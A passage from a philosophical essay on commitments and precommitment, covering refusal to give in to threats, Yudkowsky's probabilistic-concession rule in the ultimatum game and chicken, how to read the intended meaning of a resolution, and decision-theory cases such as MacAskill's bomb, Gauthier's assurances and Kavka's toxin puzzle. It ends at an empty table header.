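Taxes are harder to classify. One participant described them as part willing trade, part solution to a collective action problem and part threat. Imprisoning someone costs the state money and does not recover the unpaid tax. If the only point of prison is to frighten people into paying, the demand fits the definition. (Another participant contrasted this with exiling murderers, which a state might want to do even if it deterred nobody.) Yet refusing to pay would not serve the rule's purpose. While everyone else pays, one person's refusal gives the state no reason to stop taxing, so she goes to prison without achieving anything. Some defenders of the rule replied that taxes are not clearly unfair, since most people want everyone to contribute to a working government.

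A sceptic in the debate pointed out that the state gains by punishing a tax evader, because this keeps other people paying. If that gain counts, taxes may no longer meet the definition of a threat, but then some extortion may not either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that members of the mafia might gain respect and authority by carrying out threats, and that doing so makes their future threats more credible. If a gangster gained more from this than he lost by burning down a shop, his demand for protection money would not count as a threat, and the shopkeeper should pay. According to the article, such signalling effects are probably bad for the threatener in most cases, though this is far from clear.

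The most troublesome case was that of bandits who tell an isolated farming family to hand over half its wheat or die. Suppose the family has 100 sacks, and the bandits would suffer injuries as bad as losing 60 sacks if they killed the family and took the wheat. They would rather have 50 sacks without a fight, but fighting would still leave them 40 sacks better off than going away. Under the definition they are not making a threat, so the family should hand over the wheat. If the bandits used the same words but their injuries would be as bad as losing 130 sacks, attacking would leave them 30 sacks worse off than going away, and the family should refuse.

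One participant complained that this weakens the rule substantially. People following it now have to work out whether each demand is a threat in the technical sense, and people making demands have an incentive to exaggerate. Bandits, for example, should always act as if they are willing to kill, even when bluffing, and the farmers must either call the bluff or submit. The participant concluded that the policy is much more complex than "don't give in to threats".

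Another participant asked which simpler policy this was being compared with, since the simple rule also has to say what a threat is. In answer, the complainant offered the wording about X and Y. The reply was that "otherwise" is ambiguous too. It could mean only that the farmers will be safe if they hand over the wheat, or also that the bandits will attack if they don't. The rule presumably also needs to say that the farmers don't want Y and were not already going to do X. The complainant largely agreed. So the plain wording was less simple than it looked, but this doesn't answer the point about bluffing, which arises because the definition depends on something bandits can hide.

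Others defended the rule that people should never give in to threats, which members of dath ilan, a society in Yudkowsky's fiction, are taught, by narrowing its scope. One participant took the claim to be that a sufficiently coordinated society could adopt such a policy, not that an isolated family should. Such a society might require people to give up their citizenship before moving to a remote farm, so that their surrender would not damage its reputation. Another thought that the characters believe the rule although it isn't strictly true, and that it works partly as a self-fulfilling prophecy. If so, a family that follows the rule literally outside such a society risks the threat being carried out and lacks the protection the society would provide.

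The definition also covers some of the commitments that people make to protect themselves. In the ultimatum game, suppose that $10 is at stake and the responder announces that she will reject any offer below $5. Rejecting $4 would cost her $4, so her announcement is a threat, and a proposer who never gives in to threats should ignore it. Participants suggested that the definition must tacitly exempt demands for a fair share. But then the rule depends on the meaning of "fair" as well as "threat", and people disagree about what is fair. (What happens when both sides commit themselves to incompatible demands is a separate problem.)

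### Conceding just too rarely to reward the demand

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to serve the purpose of the rule without a blanket refusal. The reference article *Ultimatum Game* describes it for a responder who considers $5 fair. She accepts a lower offer with a probability that leaves the proposer slightly worse off, on average, than if he had offered $5, so a proposer who foresees this has no incentive to offer less. Rejecting every lower offer would also deter him, but then two people who disagreed by a cent about what was fair would both get nothing.

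If he demands $6 and offers her $4, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. At exactly 5/6, he would expect 5/6 × $6 = $5, the same as from a fair offer. At 83%, he expects $4.98, so he gains nothing by demanding more than his share. She expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32, whereas she would get nothing if she always refused.

The table shows the limit for each offer and the acceptance rates that *Ultimatum Game* quotes from one experimental paper. The last column shows each rate multiplied by what the proposer keeps.

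| Offer | Proposer keeps | Responder accepts with probability below | People accepted | Proposer's expected gain from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | (always accepts) | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | $6 | 83.3% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | $7 | 71.4% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | $8 | 62.5% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | $9 | 55.6% | 20% | $1.80 |

Against these people, a proposer did best by offering $5, but earned only six cents more than with the next best offer. They rejected the lowest offers much more often than was needed to make those offers unprofitable. The article suggests that this may make sense where some responders are too soft. For example, if most people accept $3 with 70% probability, the proposer earns $4.90 on average from offering it to them, but he earns $6.30 from a few "doves" who accept it with 90% probability. If more than one person in 14 is a dove, a proposer who can't tell them apart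 does better by offering everyone $3. How far "slightly below" should be therefore depends on how other people respond, and a responder who ignores them can repeat the mistake of the 80% rule.

Responders also seem to consider more than the amount offered. When the experimenter doesn't allow the proposer to offer more than $2, responders are far more likely to accept $2. Refusing can't encourage a better offer if no better offer was possible. A responder committed to "never accept less than $3" would have to refuse the $2 if the commitment is read literally, but not if it was meant to discourage unfair offers.

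The recipe extends to other games. The agent works out a fair outcome and tries to coordinate on it. If the other side insists on more, she concedes with a probability just low enough that insisting doesn't pay. Let F be what the other side would get from the fair outcome, D what it gets if she concedes to the demand, and R what it gets if she refuses. If she concedes with probability *p*, the other side expects pD + (1 − p)R. This is less than F as long as

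p < (F − R) / (D − R).

In the ultimatum game above, F is $5, D is $6 and R is zero, which gives 5/6.

Advocates of the recipe also apply it to chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If one swerves, the swerver loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. A fair arrangement is to toss a coin for who swerves, which is worth (5 − 1)/2 = 2 to each. Suppose one driver commits himself to going straight. The formula gives a limit of 102/105, or about 97.1%, so the other driver swerves with 97% probability. The committed driver then expects

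0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

less than the 2 he could have had from the coin toss. His opponent expects to lose 3.97. That is much better than the certain loss of 100 if she never swerves, but worse than the loss of 1 if she always does. She accepts the extra risk so that drivers who can foresee her policy will have no reason to commit themselves against her.

The formula also explains why the forum's definition of a threat was on the right track. If R is at least as large as F, the other side loses nothing by making the demand even if she always refuses, so refusing can't discourage it. If F is what the other side would have had without making the demand, then R is below F exactly when carrying out the demand would leave it worse off than never having made it, which is how the forum defined a threat. For the bandits, F is zero. When fighting would leave them 40 sacks better off, R is 40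 and refusal doesn't deter them. When fighting would cost them 30 sacks, R is −30 and D is 50, so the family can hand over the wheat with any probability below 30/80, or 37.5%, and still deter them, which makes "never" stricter than the purpose required.

### Easier to state, harder to apply

The rule is meant to ensure that others gain nothing by making threats. This purpose is easier to state than any list of forbidden concessions, which would have to include blackmail, exempt most mortgages, cover taxes, and treat differently two groups of bandits that make the same demand. But a list is easier to apply, because a later self only needs to recognise which entry fits her case. To apply the purpose directly, she has to estimate F, D and R, which depend on someone else's costs and opportunities.

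If these estimates are wrong, the policy can fail to deter unfair demands. Suppose the committed driver in the game of chicken would lose only 10 in a crash because his car is sturdier than his opponent realises. The limit is then 12/15, or 80%. If she swerves with 97% probability, he expects 4.55, more than twice the fair amount, so he gains by committing himself. Yudkowsky's 2013 post adds that an agent must account for the other side's outside opportunities. Selling someone half the usual quantity at an unfairly low price does not penalise him if he can buy the other half next door on the same terms, because he then gets the full quantity for less than the fair price.

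The chance of a second offer also changes the calculation. Suppose a proposer demands $9 of the $10, and the responder accepts about half the time. If he can follow up with a fair offer whenever she refuses, he expects 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $5 = $7. He now gets $5 instead of nothing when she refuses, so R equals F and the formula gives a limit of zero. Participants in the forum discussion concluded without the formula that she should always reject the first offer from someone like this. One of them objected that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as learning that the goods are worth more. An agent committed to ignoring every later offer would miss those trades, so she also has to judge why the offer improved.

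She even has to judge whether anyone is making a demand at all. *Ultimatum Game* says nobody should reject the "offer" of a field that yields an unfair amount of grain, because the field doesn't respond to anyone's policy. A robot programmed to reject anything below $9 is different if somebody built it to extract $9. A proposer who always paid such robots would encourage people to build more of them, so the article advises offering the $9 with at most 55% probability. To the proposer, though, the robot may look as unresponsive to her choice as the field does.

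Advocates of the recipe recommend that someone who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs never give in to a threat. But the forum's definition of a threat depends on those payoffs, so she can't use it to tell whether she is facing one. The farmers who can't guess how badly a fight would hurt the bandits are in this position.

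## What counts as the intended meaning of a commitment?

The traveller at the cash machine wants to follow the policy she was trying to state, but "what she meant" could be the conventional meaning of her words, the cases she pictured when she chose them, the purpose she was pursuing, or the answer she would have given if someone had shown her this case. If the driver is standing beside her and asking for the money, her policy requires her to pay him under all four readings. The readings can require different things if he asks her to take the money to his daughter.

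### Four candidates at the cash machine

Conventional meaning can be wider than a literal reading. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick considers what someone owes when the two sides of a promise understood it differently. He asks what an average person would expect in the circumstances, given customary language and the customary tacit understandings between people in that relationship. Taken strictly, "pay the driver" doesn't cover paying his daughter. But most people would say that a customer has paid the plumber if she gives the money to his wife at his request, so custom probably covers the daughter too. It would less clearly cover burning the money at the driver's request.

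The traveller pictured the driver waiting at the machine and imagined no case involving his daughter. If her resolution covers only the cases she imagined, she is free to go home with the $1,000. But she didn't picture rain either, and nobody thinks rain would release her from the resolution. She needs more than a list of pictured cases to explain why the driver's absence matters and the weather doesn't.

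Her purpose might supply the explanation, but it has to be described carefully. If she was only trying to get out of the desert alive, she has already succeeded, and paying anyone now does nothing more for that purpose. Her purpose still supports payment only if she was trying to be the kind of agent whom the driver would expect to give up $1,000 in whatever way he would accept. To act on that purpose, she has to pay the daughter.

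We can find the author's answer by imagining a companion in the desert who asks the dying traveller, while the driver reads her face, "What if he sends you to his daughter with the money?" She says that she will go. The companion has to ask what she will do if the case arises, without telling her that it will. If the companion had told her that she would certainly be rescued and that the driver would then leave, she might have answered that she would keep the money.

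### When purpose and the author's answer disagree

Bratman describes a diner who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. A second glass of wine would spoil the work, so she adopts a policy of drinking only one. She knows that when someone offers her the second glass, she will briefly value drinking it, just this once, more than refusing.

Suppose a power cut makes work impossible one evening. The diner adopted her one-glass policy to protect her work, so if she goes by that purpose, she can have the second glass. But suppose that, if asked about power cuts when she adopted the policy, she would have said, "One glass even then, because once I start deciding which evenings count, I'll find an excuse every night." If she goes by that answer, she must refuse.

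Avoiding excuses may have been part of her purpose, but she can discover this only by working out what she would have said, so her purpose is no longer an independent guide. Klass (2009), in *A Conditional Intent to Perform*, mentions a real policy with the same feature. The food columnist Mark Bittman eats "vegan until six" for his health and the environment. Those reasons support a vegan dinner just as well, so someone who interpreted the policy only by them would extend it to dinner, which Bittman specifically wanted to leave out. He chose the six o'clock limit because he wanted a moderate plan that he would stick to.

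According to Bratman, the diner has a reason to defer to her policy because it organises her thought and action over time, and so better represents where she stands than her preference for a second glass, which concerns only this evening. He also says that a present preference normally overrides an earlier policy, and calls the opposite view "policy worship". Temptation is different because she knows she would regret giving in and be glad to have refused. During the power cut she has no work to lose, so the argument from regret favours the second glass unless one exception would lead to others.

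She can also block the policy for one unusual evening without abandoning it, because it still applies to every other dinner. The traveller's resolution covers only one payment, so making an exception for that payment would mean abandoning the resolution entirely.

### What a resolution has to withstand

Someone who makes a commitment may not foresee every case, but she usually foresees what will tempt her. Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention whose function includes defeating contrary inclinations the agent fears she may develop. If she resolves to work this evening and gives in to the temptations she foresaw, she is open to the charge of weakness of will. That charge is more serious than fickleness, the worst she could be accused of if she dropped a plan to eat at one restaurant because she now preferred another.

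Holton does not count every broken resolution as weakness. The revision must be unreasonable, and the desire behind it must be of the kind that the agent formed the resolution to defeat. If someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and after a day is far thirstier than she expected, Holton thinks it would be stubborn of her to continue. (When it is reasonable to reconsider is a separate question.)

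The traveller made her resolution in order to overcome her wish to keep $1,000. If that wish persuades her that "the driver" excludes his daughter, she is giving in to the inclination she meant to resist. If she instead hesitates because the woman around the corner looks like a swindler, acting on that worry would not be weakness of will, because her resolution wasn't meant to overcome it. Holton's account can't settle what "the driver" meant, but it gives her reason to distrust a reading she reached because she wanted the money.

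### Conditions that nobody states

The traveller might also wonder whether her resolution contained an unspoken condition, such as "if the driver is there to collect". Philosophers of intention disagree about how such conditions work. As Klass points out, nobody who says "I intend to go to the faculty meeting" intends to go even if it is cancelled, so every intention can seem conditional.

Klass, a legal scholar, asks which undisclosed conditions make a promise fraudulent. In one case, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a finding of fraud against the owner of a commercial building who had told a tenant that she intended to buy the adjacent lot for parking. She intended to buy it only if she could find a tenant for a building she proposed to put up there. Neither side would have expected her to buy the lot if a flood had destroyed it, but leaving that condition unstated did not make her statement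 misleading.

To explain the difference, Klass imagines Jones, who owns a coffee shop and signs a contract to buy the building next door. She intends to complete the purchase only if she gets a construction loan. If she doesn't get the loan and doesn't buy, nobody would say she has changed her mind. If she backs out because a Starbucks is opening across the street, people probably would say she has changed her mind, even though she would have said, if asked, that a Starbucks would make her reconsider. Klass calls the loan a foreground condition and the absence of a Starbucks a background condition.

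The philosopher Kenneth Campbell argued that an intention can't contain a condition that never occurred to the agent. This would support limiting a commitment to the cases its author pictured. Klass objects that whether a possibility crosses someone's mind may make no practical difference. Suppose Jones would give up the purchase if someone offered her a million dollars to open a skydiving school. If she briefly considers this unlikely offer and carries on as before, it would be odd to say that her intention has become conditional. Klass instead distinguishes foreground from background conditions by how Jones plans. She treats a foreground condition as an open question and can plan for both outcomes, but she takes it for granted that a background condition will (or won't) hold.

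The traveller can look for this in her memories of the desert. If she planned what to do with the money in case the driver didn't wait, she was treating his presence as uncertain, and she may have intended to keep the $1,000 if he was gone. If she just assumed he would be there, that doesn't show that payment depended on it. She still has to ask whether she would have seen his absence as a reason not to pay. Klass describes Jones's attitude to the Starbucks by what Jones would have said if asked, and the traveller can describe her own attitude the same way.

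Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, argues that most intentions carry unstated conditions in their "deep structure". He distinguishes two kinds of condition with an example from Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, in which Donna Elvira sings that if she finds Giovanni and he does not return to her, she will tear out his heart. Finding him is an enabling condition, because she can't kill him otherwise. His failure to return is a restrictive condition, because she could kill him even if he came back but chooses to give him another chance.

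If the traveller intended to put the money in the driver's hand, his presence is an enabling condition, and she can no longer do it because he is absent. If she intended to give up $1,000 as he directed, his absence doesn't prevent her from doing so. She therefore has to know which act she intended before she can say what conditions it had.

Ferrero and Klass also disagree about a loophole. Suppose the traveller had resolved to pay "if the driver is with me at the cash machine", and then slipped out of his car at a traffic light. Ferrero thinks she has made her intention moot rather than carried it out, since she could carry it out only by paying him at the machine. Klass thinks that such an intention, considered alone, leaves her free to prevent the condition from being met. Similarly, a speaker who intends to present an old paper if the new one isn't finished can rationally do everything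 possible to finish the new one. If slipping away is wrong, Klass thinks that is because of the traveller's other intentions and her reasons for making the resolution. Klass deliberately leaves those reasons out of the intention, while granting that a "thicker" conception would be coherent. On the thinner conception, someone who interprets a commitment by its purpose draws on more than what its author intended.

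Gillessen (2016), in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, argues that ordinary intentions don't need hidden conditions. For example, Schmidt intends to go to the theatre at seven. If he intended to go no matter what, he could properly infer that he intends to go even if an earthquake has devastated the city. He can't, so he never intended to go no matter what, and his intention needs no hidden clause about earthquakes. Other inferences of this kind are acceptable: a saleswoman who has chosen Highway 101 over an equally good route can say, when asked, that she intends to take it even if it rains.

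If Gillessen is right, the traveller has to decide whether going from "I will pay the driver" to "I will pay his daughter if he asks me to" is more like the inference about rain or the one about the earthquake. She doesn't need to find a hidden clause about daughters in her resolution. The inference seems much closer to the one about rain, since paying the daughter costs her the same amount and gives the driver what he asked for.

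### Why the rule for promises does not carry over

The traveller also made the driver a promise. Paley holds in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* that a promise binds in the sense in which the promiser, when making it, believed the promisee understood it. Suppose the traveller said "I'll give you a thousand", secretly meaning yen, and knew that the driver was thinking of dollars. By Paley's rule she owes him dollars. If her private meaning counted, she could reduce what she owed by secretly meaning a smaller sum, and if only the driver's understanding counted, he could hold her to $10,000 because he had misheard her. Sidgwick, summarising what people clearly agree on about promises, likewise requires the promiser to have a clear belief about how the promisee understood the promise.

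A resolution is a commitment a person makes to herself. If her later self takes the place of the promisee, Paley's rule tells her to follow the words in the sense in which the author expected her to take them. But the author presumably expected her to take them as they were meant, so the rule doesn't help her work out what was meant. A promisee who stands to lose from a lax reading will also object to it, while the later self stands to gain from one. And a promisee can release the promiser, but a later self who could release herself whenever she liked would hardly be bound. The driver relies on the traveller's resolution too, but through his forecast of her conduct and not through her words.

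Liberman (2015), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that a promise expresses a resolution, and that the obligation to keep the promise comes at least partly from the norms on resolutions. She wants to account for cases such as deathbed promises, where the usual reasons for keeping a promise may be missing. If she is right, agents can't simply use the rules for promises to work out what their resolutions require, because those rules partly depend on what resolutions require.

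Promises do have a remedy that resolutions lack. Liberman holds that someone who breaks a valid promise, even for a good reason, nearly always owes the promisee something, such as an explanation, an apology or the next best thing. So even if the traveller had promised only to pay the driver in person, giving the money to the driver's daughter would be an obvious way to make amends. If the traveller had only resolved to pay, she wouldn't owe anyone amends.

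Sidgwick describes another problem with oaths of office and other promises that have a fixed form of words. If enough people take the words in a strained sense for long enough, a new general understanding replaces the old one. With a private resolution, only the agent's own usage can drift. If the diner repeatedly decides that a large glass counts as one, "one glass" may come to mean a large glass to her, and she would then be unable to tell from her own usage how much the author meant to allow.

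### When the author had no view, or two purposes

The traveller may have had no intention about the daughter. In that case, the traveller's later self is constructing an intended meaning rather than discovering one.

Asking what the author would have said does not avoid this problem. *Uncertainty and Intention* (Lennertz, 2023) distinguishes having a conditional intention now from expecting to form an intention later. If someone intends to drive to the store for eggs tonight provided it is still open, she already has a reason not to lend out her car. Someone who expects to want snacks after a few drinks, but now thinks going to the store is a bad idea, does not yet intend to go. When the traveller imagines herself saying "Yes, I'll pay his daughter", she may be imagining a new decision that the question would have prompted, not an intention she already had.

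The best reply is to accept that the meaning is constructed but deny that it is arbitrary. Paley compares someone trying to learn God's will to an ambassador who follows his instructions where they are clear and otherwise goes by what he knows of his sovereign's general intentions. The sovereign may never have thought about a particular matter, but an ambassador who responded to it by giving away a province would usually have got those intentions wrong. Similarly, the traveller knows that the author was desperate not to be left behind. The author would very probably have agreed to pay the daughter however one put the question, as long as one didn't tell her that she would be rescued.

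Other people are less consistent about what their commitments mean. The diner might have said "One glass, always" the morning after a wasted evening, and "Of course you can have another during a power cut" a week later. If she adopted her policy between those two times, there may be no fact about which answer she would have given then.

An author can also have two purposes that later conflict. The diner wanted both a pleasant dinner and a productive evening, and one glass allowed her to have both. Suppose tonight's wine is so strong that even one glass will ruin her work. Roy's model in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* makes this problem precise. It treats an agent's goals as what she is committed to, and each intention as a set of outcomes, any of which would satisfy it. The intentions in a rational plan must share at least one outcome. Tonight no outcome includes both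 wine with dinner and productive work, so no choice fulfils both intentions.

The diner can't tell from the policy she chose which purpose mattered more. Let *w* be the value to her of an evening's work, g₁ the pleasure of the first glass and g₂ the pleasure of the second. Because she chose one glass over two, *w* must be greater than g₂, but tonight she has to compare *w* with g₁. Her choice of one glass over none doesn't help, since one ordinary glass never kept her from working. If g₂ is 3 and *w* is 5, she should drink tonight if g₁ is 8 and abstain if it is 4, and both values of g₁ fit the policy she chose.

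She may know from other decisions how much she values a first glass. If she doesn't, she can do what Ferrero suggests for intentions that can't be pursued together: give one up, add conditions, or put one ahead of the other. But then she is making a new decision rather than interpreting the old one. Sidgwick accepts something similar for promises. Where custom is ambiguous or shifting, he thinks the question of what the parties can justly claim is very difficult, "if not strictly indeterminate".

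### Replacing the author with an ideal one

An updateless agent in effect follows the answer that an idealised author would give. Meacham's formula, for example, ranks complete strategies using the agent's initial credences. The idealised author has considered every case in advance, makes no calculation errors and will do whatever her strategy requires. She therefore has a view about the daughter, and if her utilities assign values to wine and work, she also knows what to do about the strong wine. Because she chooses before learning that the driver will rescue her, she can't answer that she is already safe.

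An idealised author with the same beliefs as the real author may choose a policy that the real author never intended. The player who adopted the 80% rule would have said 80% again if asked about that case, whereas the idealised author would have chosen a slightly lower probability. The idealised author's policy is better, but it corrects what the player meant instead of interpreting it.

Meacham's rule also leaves out what the real author of a commitment knows about her own weaknesses. The diner would have said "One glass even then" because she expected to make excuses. The rule assumes that the diner, like the alcoholic at the bar, will follow her whole strategy, so the idealised diner needs no protection against excuses and takes the second glass during the power cut. If the real diner does the same, and was right to expect excuses, she will soon be drinking two glasses every night.

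The real author also leaves evidence, such as the words she chose, the plans she made and what she remembers being afraid of. Her later self can check a reading of the commitment against this evidence. But the later self has to calculate the idealised author's answer, and she does so at the cash machine with $1,000 in her hand.

The idealised author also never resolved to do anything. If the traveller pays because she once resolved to, and not because she accepts the updateless rule, she has reason to care what she was trying to do when she made that resolution in the desert, including the parts a better reasoner would have done differently.

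## How can an agent tell a misstated commitment from one that has become costly?

An agent who follows what she meant by a commitment, rather than what she said, can escape any commitment by saying "this is not what I meant". The employer who promised to dismiss the night staff if stock went missing can say this truthfully after the burst pipe, but the traveller can also say it as she walks away from the cash machine with $1,000. Her reluctance to pay isn't evidence that she misstated her commitment, since she needed one only because she expected to be reluctant. To tell her case from the employer's, she needs a test that doesn't depend on how she feels about the outcome.

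### Writing the exception down

The following test combines ideas from the literature on precommitment and is not an established method. The later self writes her reading as an explicit exception, such as "I will pay the driver, unless ...". She then asks whether her earlier self would have included that exception, given how likely the case seemed beforehand, and whether a predictor who foresaw the exception would have withheld the benefit. If her earlier self would have included it and the predictor would still have given the benefit, the commitment was misstated. Otherwise, her earlier self stated the commitment as she meant it, and keeping it has merely become costly.

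The exception "unless I am already in the city" covers every case in which the traveller would have to pay, because payment is due only in the city. A driver who foresees this exception will leave her in the desert, so nobody who wanted a ride would have included it in the commitment.

The exception "unless the driver redirects the payment, in which case I will pay whoever he names" passes. The driver still gets what he asked for, so he has no reason to drive past the author, and she would have included the exception if she had thought of it.

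The probability that an exception will apply also matters. Suppose the driver stops for anyone from whom he expects at least $900 on average, and the traveller reaches the city to find that her brother needs $1,000 for emergency treatment. If she would have given this a 1-in-1,000 chance beforehand, an exception for it lowers the driver's expected payment by only $1, and he still stops. If she cared more about her brother than about $1,000, she would have included the exception in her commitment. "Unless I have a better use for the money" would also cover her brother, but it would apply on almost every other evening too, so the driver would expect almost no payment.

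Several exceptions can together make a commitment too unreliable, even if each would be acceptable alone. Suppose the traveller has twenty unrelated exceptions in mind, each with a 1% chance of applying. Any one of them alone lowers the expected payment to $990. With all twenty, she pays with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the driver expects $818 and leaves her behind. Because he is predicting how readily she excuses herself in general, she has to ask how often she would pay if she accepted every exception that is as well justified as the one she now wants.

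### A bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which an agent will die if she keeps a commitment. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

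Schmied's version, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. It also removes the note and specifies that Omega predicted what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. The agent has made the great commitment, so she asks what it would have been best to commit to.

Let D be her loss from burning to death and K her loss from cleaning up. If she is committed to taking Left even when she sees a bomb there, Omega almost always foresees this and leaves the box empty. Her expected loss is 10⁻²⁴ × D. If she is committed to taking Right whenever she sees a bomb, she almost always sees one, and her expected loss is (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × K. Committing to Left is therefore better if

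D / K < (1 − 10⁻²⁴) / 10⁻²⁴ ≈ 10²⁴.

With MacAskill's $100 in place of the cleaning, Left is better unless avoiding this death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her, roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. (Some people think that no amount of cleaning could ever outweigh such a death. Schmied invites them to imagine a milder penalty, since the structure of the case stays the same.)

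She wants the exception "unless I can see a bomb". If she had included it, Omega would have foreseen that and put a bomb in Left. She would have avoided a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, but would have had to clean up nearly every time. The exception fails for the same reason as "unless I am already in the city", so if she believes the stated numbers, the demand to take Left is not a misstatement.

This result reverses if the story is changed slightly so that the simulated agent sees an empty box. MacAskill's original doesn't specify whether she sees a bomb. One commenter on the post pointed out that, with this change, an agent who does see a bomb can infer that the predictor has made a mistake, and should take Right. Applying the test leads to the same conclusion. An agent who takes Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb gets the same forecast as one who always takes Left, because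 the predictor examined only her response to an empty box. The exception has no downside ex ante and saves her life if the predictor errs, so anyone writing the commitment would have included it.

### What the critics reject

MacAskill rejects taking Left by appeal to a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone who can see the bomb knows that taking Left will kill her and taking Right will cost her $100. MacAskill answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by saying that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

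Schwarz took a similar position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, before MacAskill's case appeared. Suppose a very reliable but fallible predictor blackmails someone over a ruinous secret, asking for a single payment of $1, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells the victim to refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls this insane, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He thinks the history of a situation is generally irrelevant to the right choice in it, but grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

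Defenders of FDT and UDT reply that the critics judge a gamble by its result. One commenter compared them to a gambler who loses a bet despite trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational, and another to someone who calls plane passengers foolish because their plane crashed. Several also noted that Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying the driver, because once the traveller is in the city, she too is certain of each act's outcome.

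The point about the driver shows what an agent would lose by accepting the principle, but the comparison with gambling is weaker. A gambler who has lost can't take back the stake, while the agent facing the bomb can still take Right. The odds show that committing to Left was a good bet, but not that she should keep the commitment when nobody is there to enforce it.

The critics question whether the agent should keep her commitment, and neither claims that she misunderstands it. MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and agents separately. On this view, it might be right to be someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma even though defecting is the right act. Someone who applies this to the bomb can accept that the agent committed herself to Left with good reason and still hold that taking Left is irrational.

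### Doubting the story

The argument for Left also depends on believing that the predictor errs only once in 10²⁴ cases. Schmied says in a note that anyone who faced such an unlikely situation in real life should rethink their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone crazy.

Suppose that, before seeing the boxes, the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the story about Omega is false and that someone tossed a coin to decide whether to put a bomb in Left. Given her commitment to Left, her chance of seeing a bomb is 10⁻²⁴ if the story is true and 50% if it is false. If she sees one, the odds that the story is false are about 500 trillion to one.

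That is a decisive reason to take Right for an agent who acts on her current beliefs, but it doesn't settle what she committed to, because the best policy depends on how much she doubted the story beforehand. Let δ be that prior doubt. The chance that a Left-taker dies is now about δ/2, since the chance of an error by Omega is negligible in comparison. Committing to Left is better only if D/K is below about 2/δ. If δ is one in a billion, that limit falls from 10²⁴ to two billion.

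Someone who would pay $10 million to avoid this death and $100 to avoid the cleaning considers the death 100,000 times as bad (D/K = 100,000). For her, Left stops being the better policy once her doubt about the story, δ, exceeds about 1 in 50,000. Hardly anyone could have so little doubt about a story involving a dead predictor with an error rate of 10⁻²⁴. A real person making the commitment would therefore have included "unless I can see a bomb", so her later self can take Right without betraying her.

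### Gauthier's condition

A later self who can't honestly claim a misstatement might still argue that a correctly worded commitment no longer binds her. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) works out when this argument succeeds. He begins with an example adapted from Hume. Your neighbour's crops will be ready next week and yours a week later. Each of you does better if you harvest both fields together. But your neighbour is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, cares nothing for you, and will gain nothing by helping you once the first harvest is in. You know this, so you don't help, and you both harvest alone.

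Your neighbour could avoid this by sincerely assuring you of help in return. (We assume that you are a good judge of sincerity and your neighbour is a poor deceiver.) To be sincere, your neighbour must expect to have sufficient reason to help when the time comes. Gauthier finds that reason by assessing the whole course of action. Giving the assurance and honouring it is better for your neighbour than harvesting alone. Giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it would be better still, but nobody can choose that combination, because planning to break an assurance makes it insincere.

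Gauthier considers the objection that reasons can change in weight over time, so that your neighbour has most reason to help when giving the assurance but most reason not to help after the harvest. Gauthier replies that a rational person would foresee this change and so could not give a sincere assurance, just as the traveller who knows she will keep the money could not.

This argument has a limit. According to MacIntosh's (2022) summary of Gauthier's position, it is never rational to form an intention, or to act on one, if you expect acting on it to leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. The neighbour's assurance is within this limit, because helping you still leaves your neighbour better off than harvesting alone.

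Parfit (2001) describes a case that shows why Gauthier needed the limit. You regularly threaten to explode a bomb to make someone your slave. His only way to stay free is to become someone who ignores threats and to let you see this. He succeeds, but in a momentary lapse you threaten to blow you both up unless he gives you a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for him to ignore the threat and die, because he had good reason to expect the disposition to be best for him. Gauthier later held that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. This view does not support refusing the coconut, because acting on the disposition would now kill him.

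### Resolute choice and the toxin

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice gives plans more authority. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out later because it was her plan. Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with the preferences of one's current perspective. Without further conditions, resoluteness does not involve comparing the agent's life under the plan with one in which she never adopted it.

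Both approaches disagree with Kavka about a case in which an agent is paid only for intending something. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would arrive hours before you were due to drink. Kavka argues that you can't get the money, because you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink tomorrow.

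Gauthier's condition allows you to drink, because a day's illness with $1 million is better than never having formed the intention. A resolute agent also drinks. Under the test for misstatement, if you formed the intention, you can't say the next day that you meant it to lapse on payment. The exception "unless I already have the money" covers every case in which you would be paid and have to drink, so someone who included it would not, at midnight, intend to drink and would receive nothing.

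The table compares the two approaches on four cases, supposing in each that the agent adopted the plan beforehand.

| Case | If she keeps the plan | If she had never adopted it | Gauthier's condition | Resolute choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
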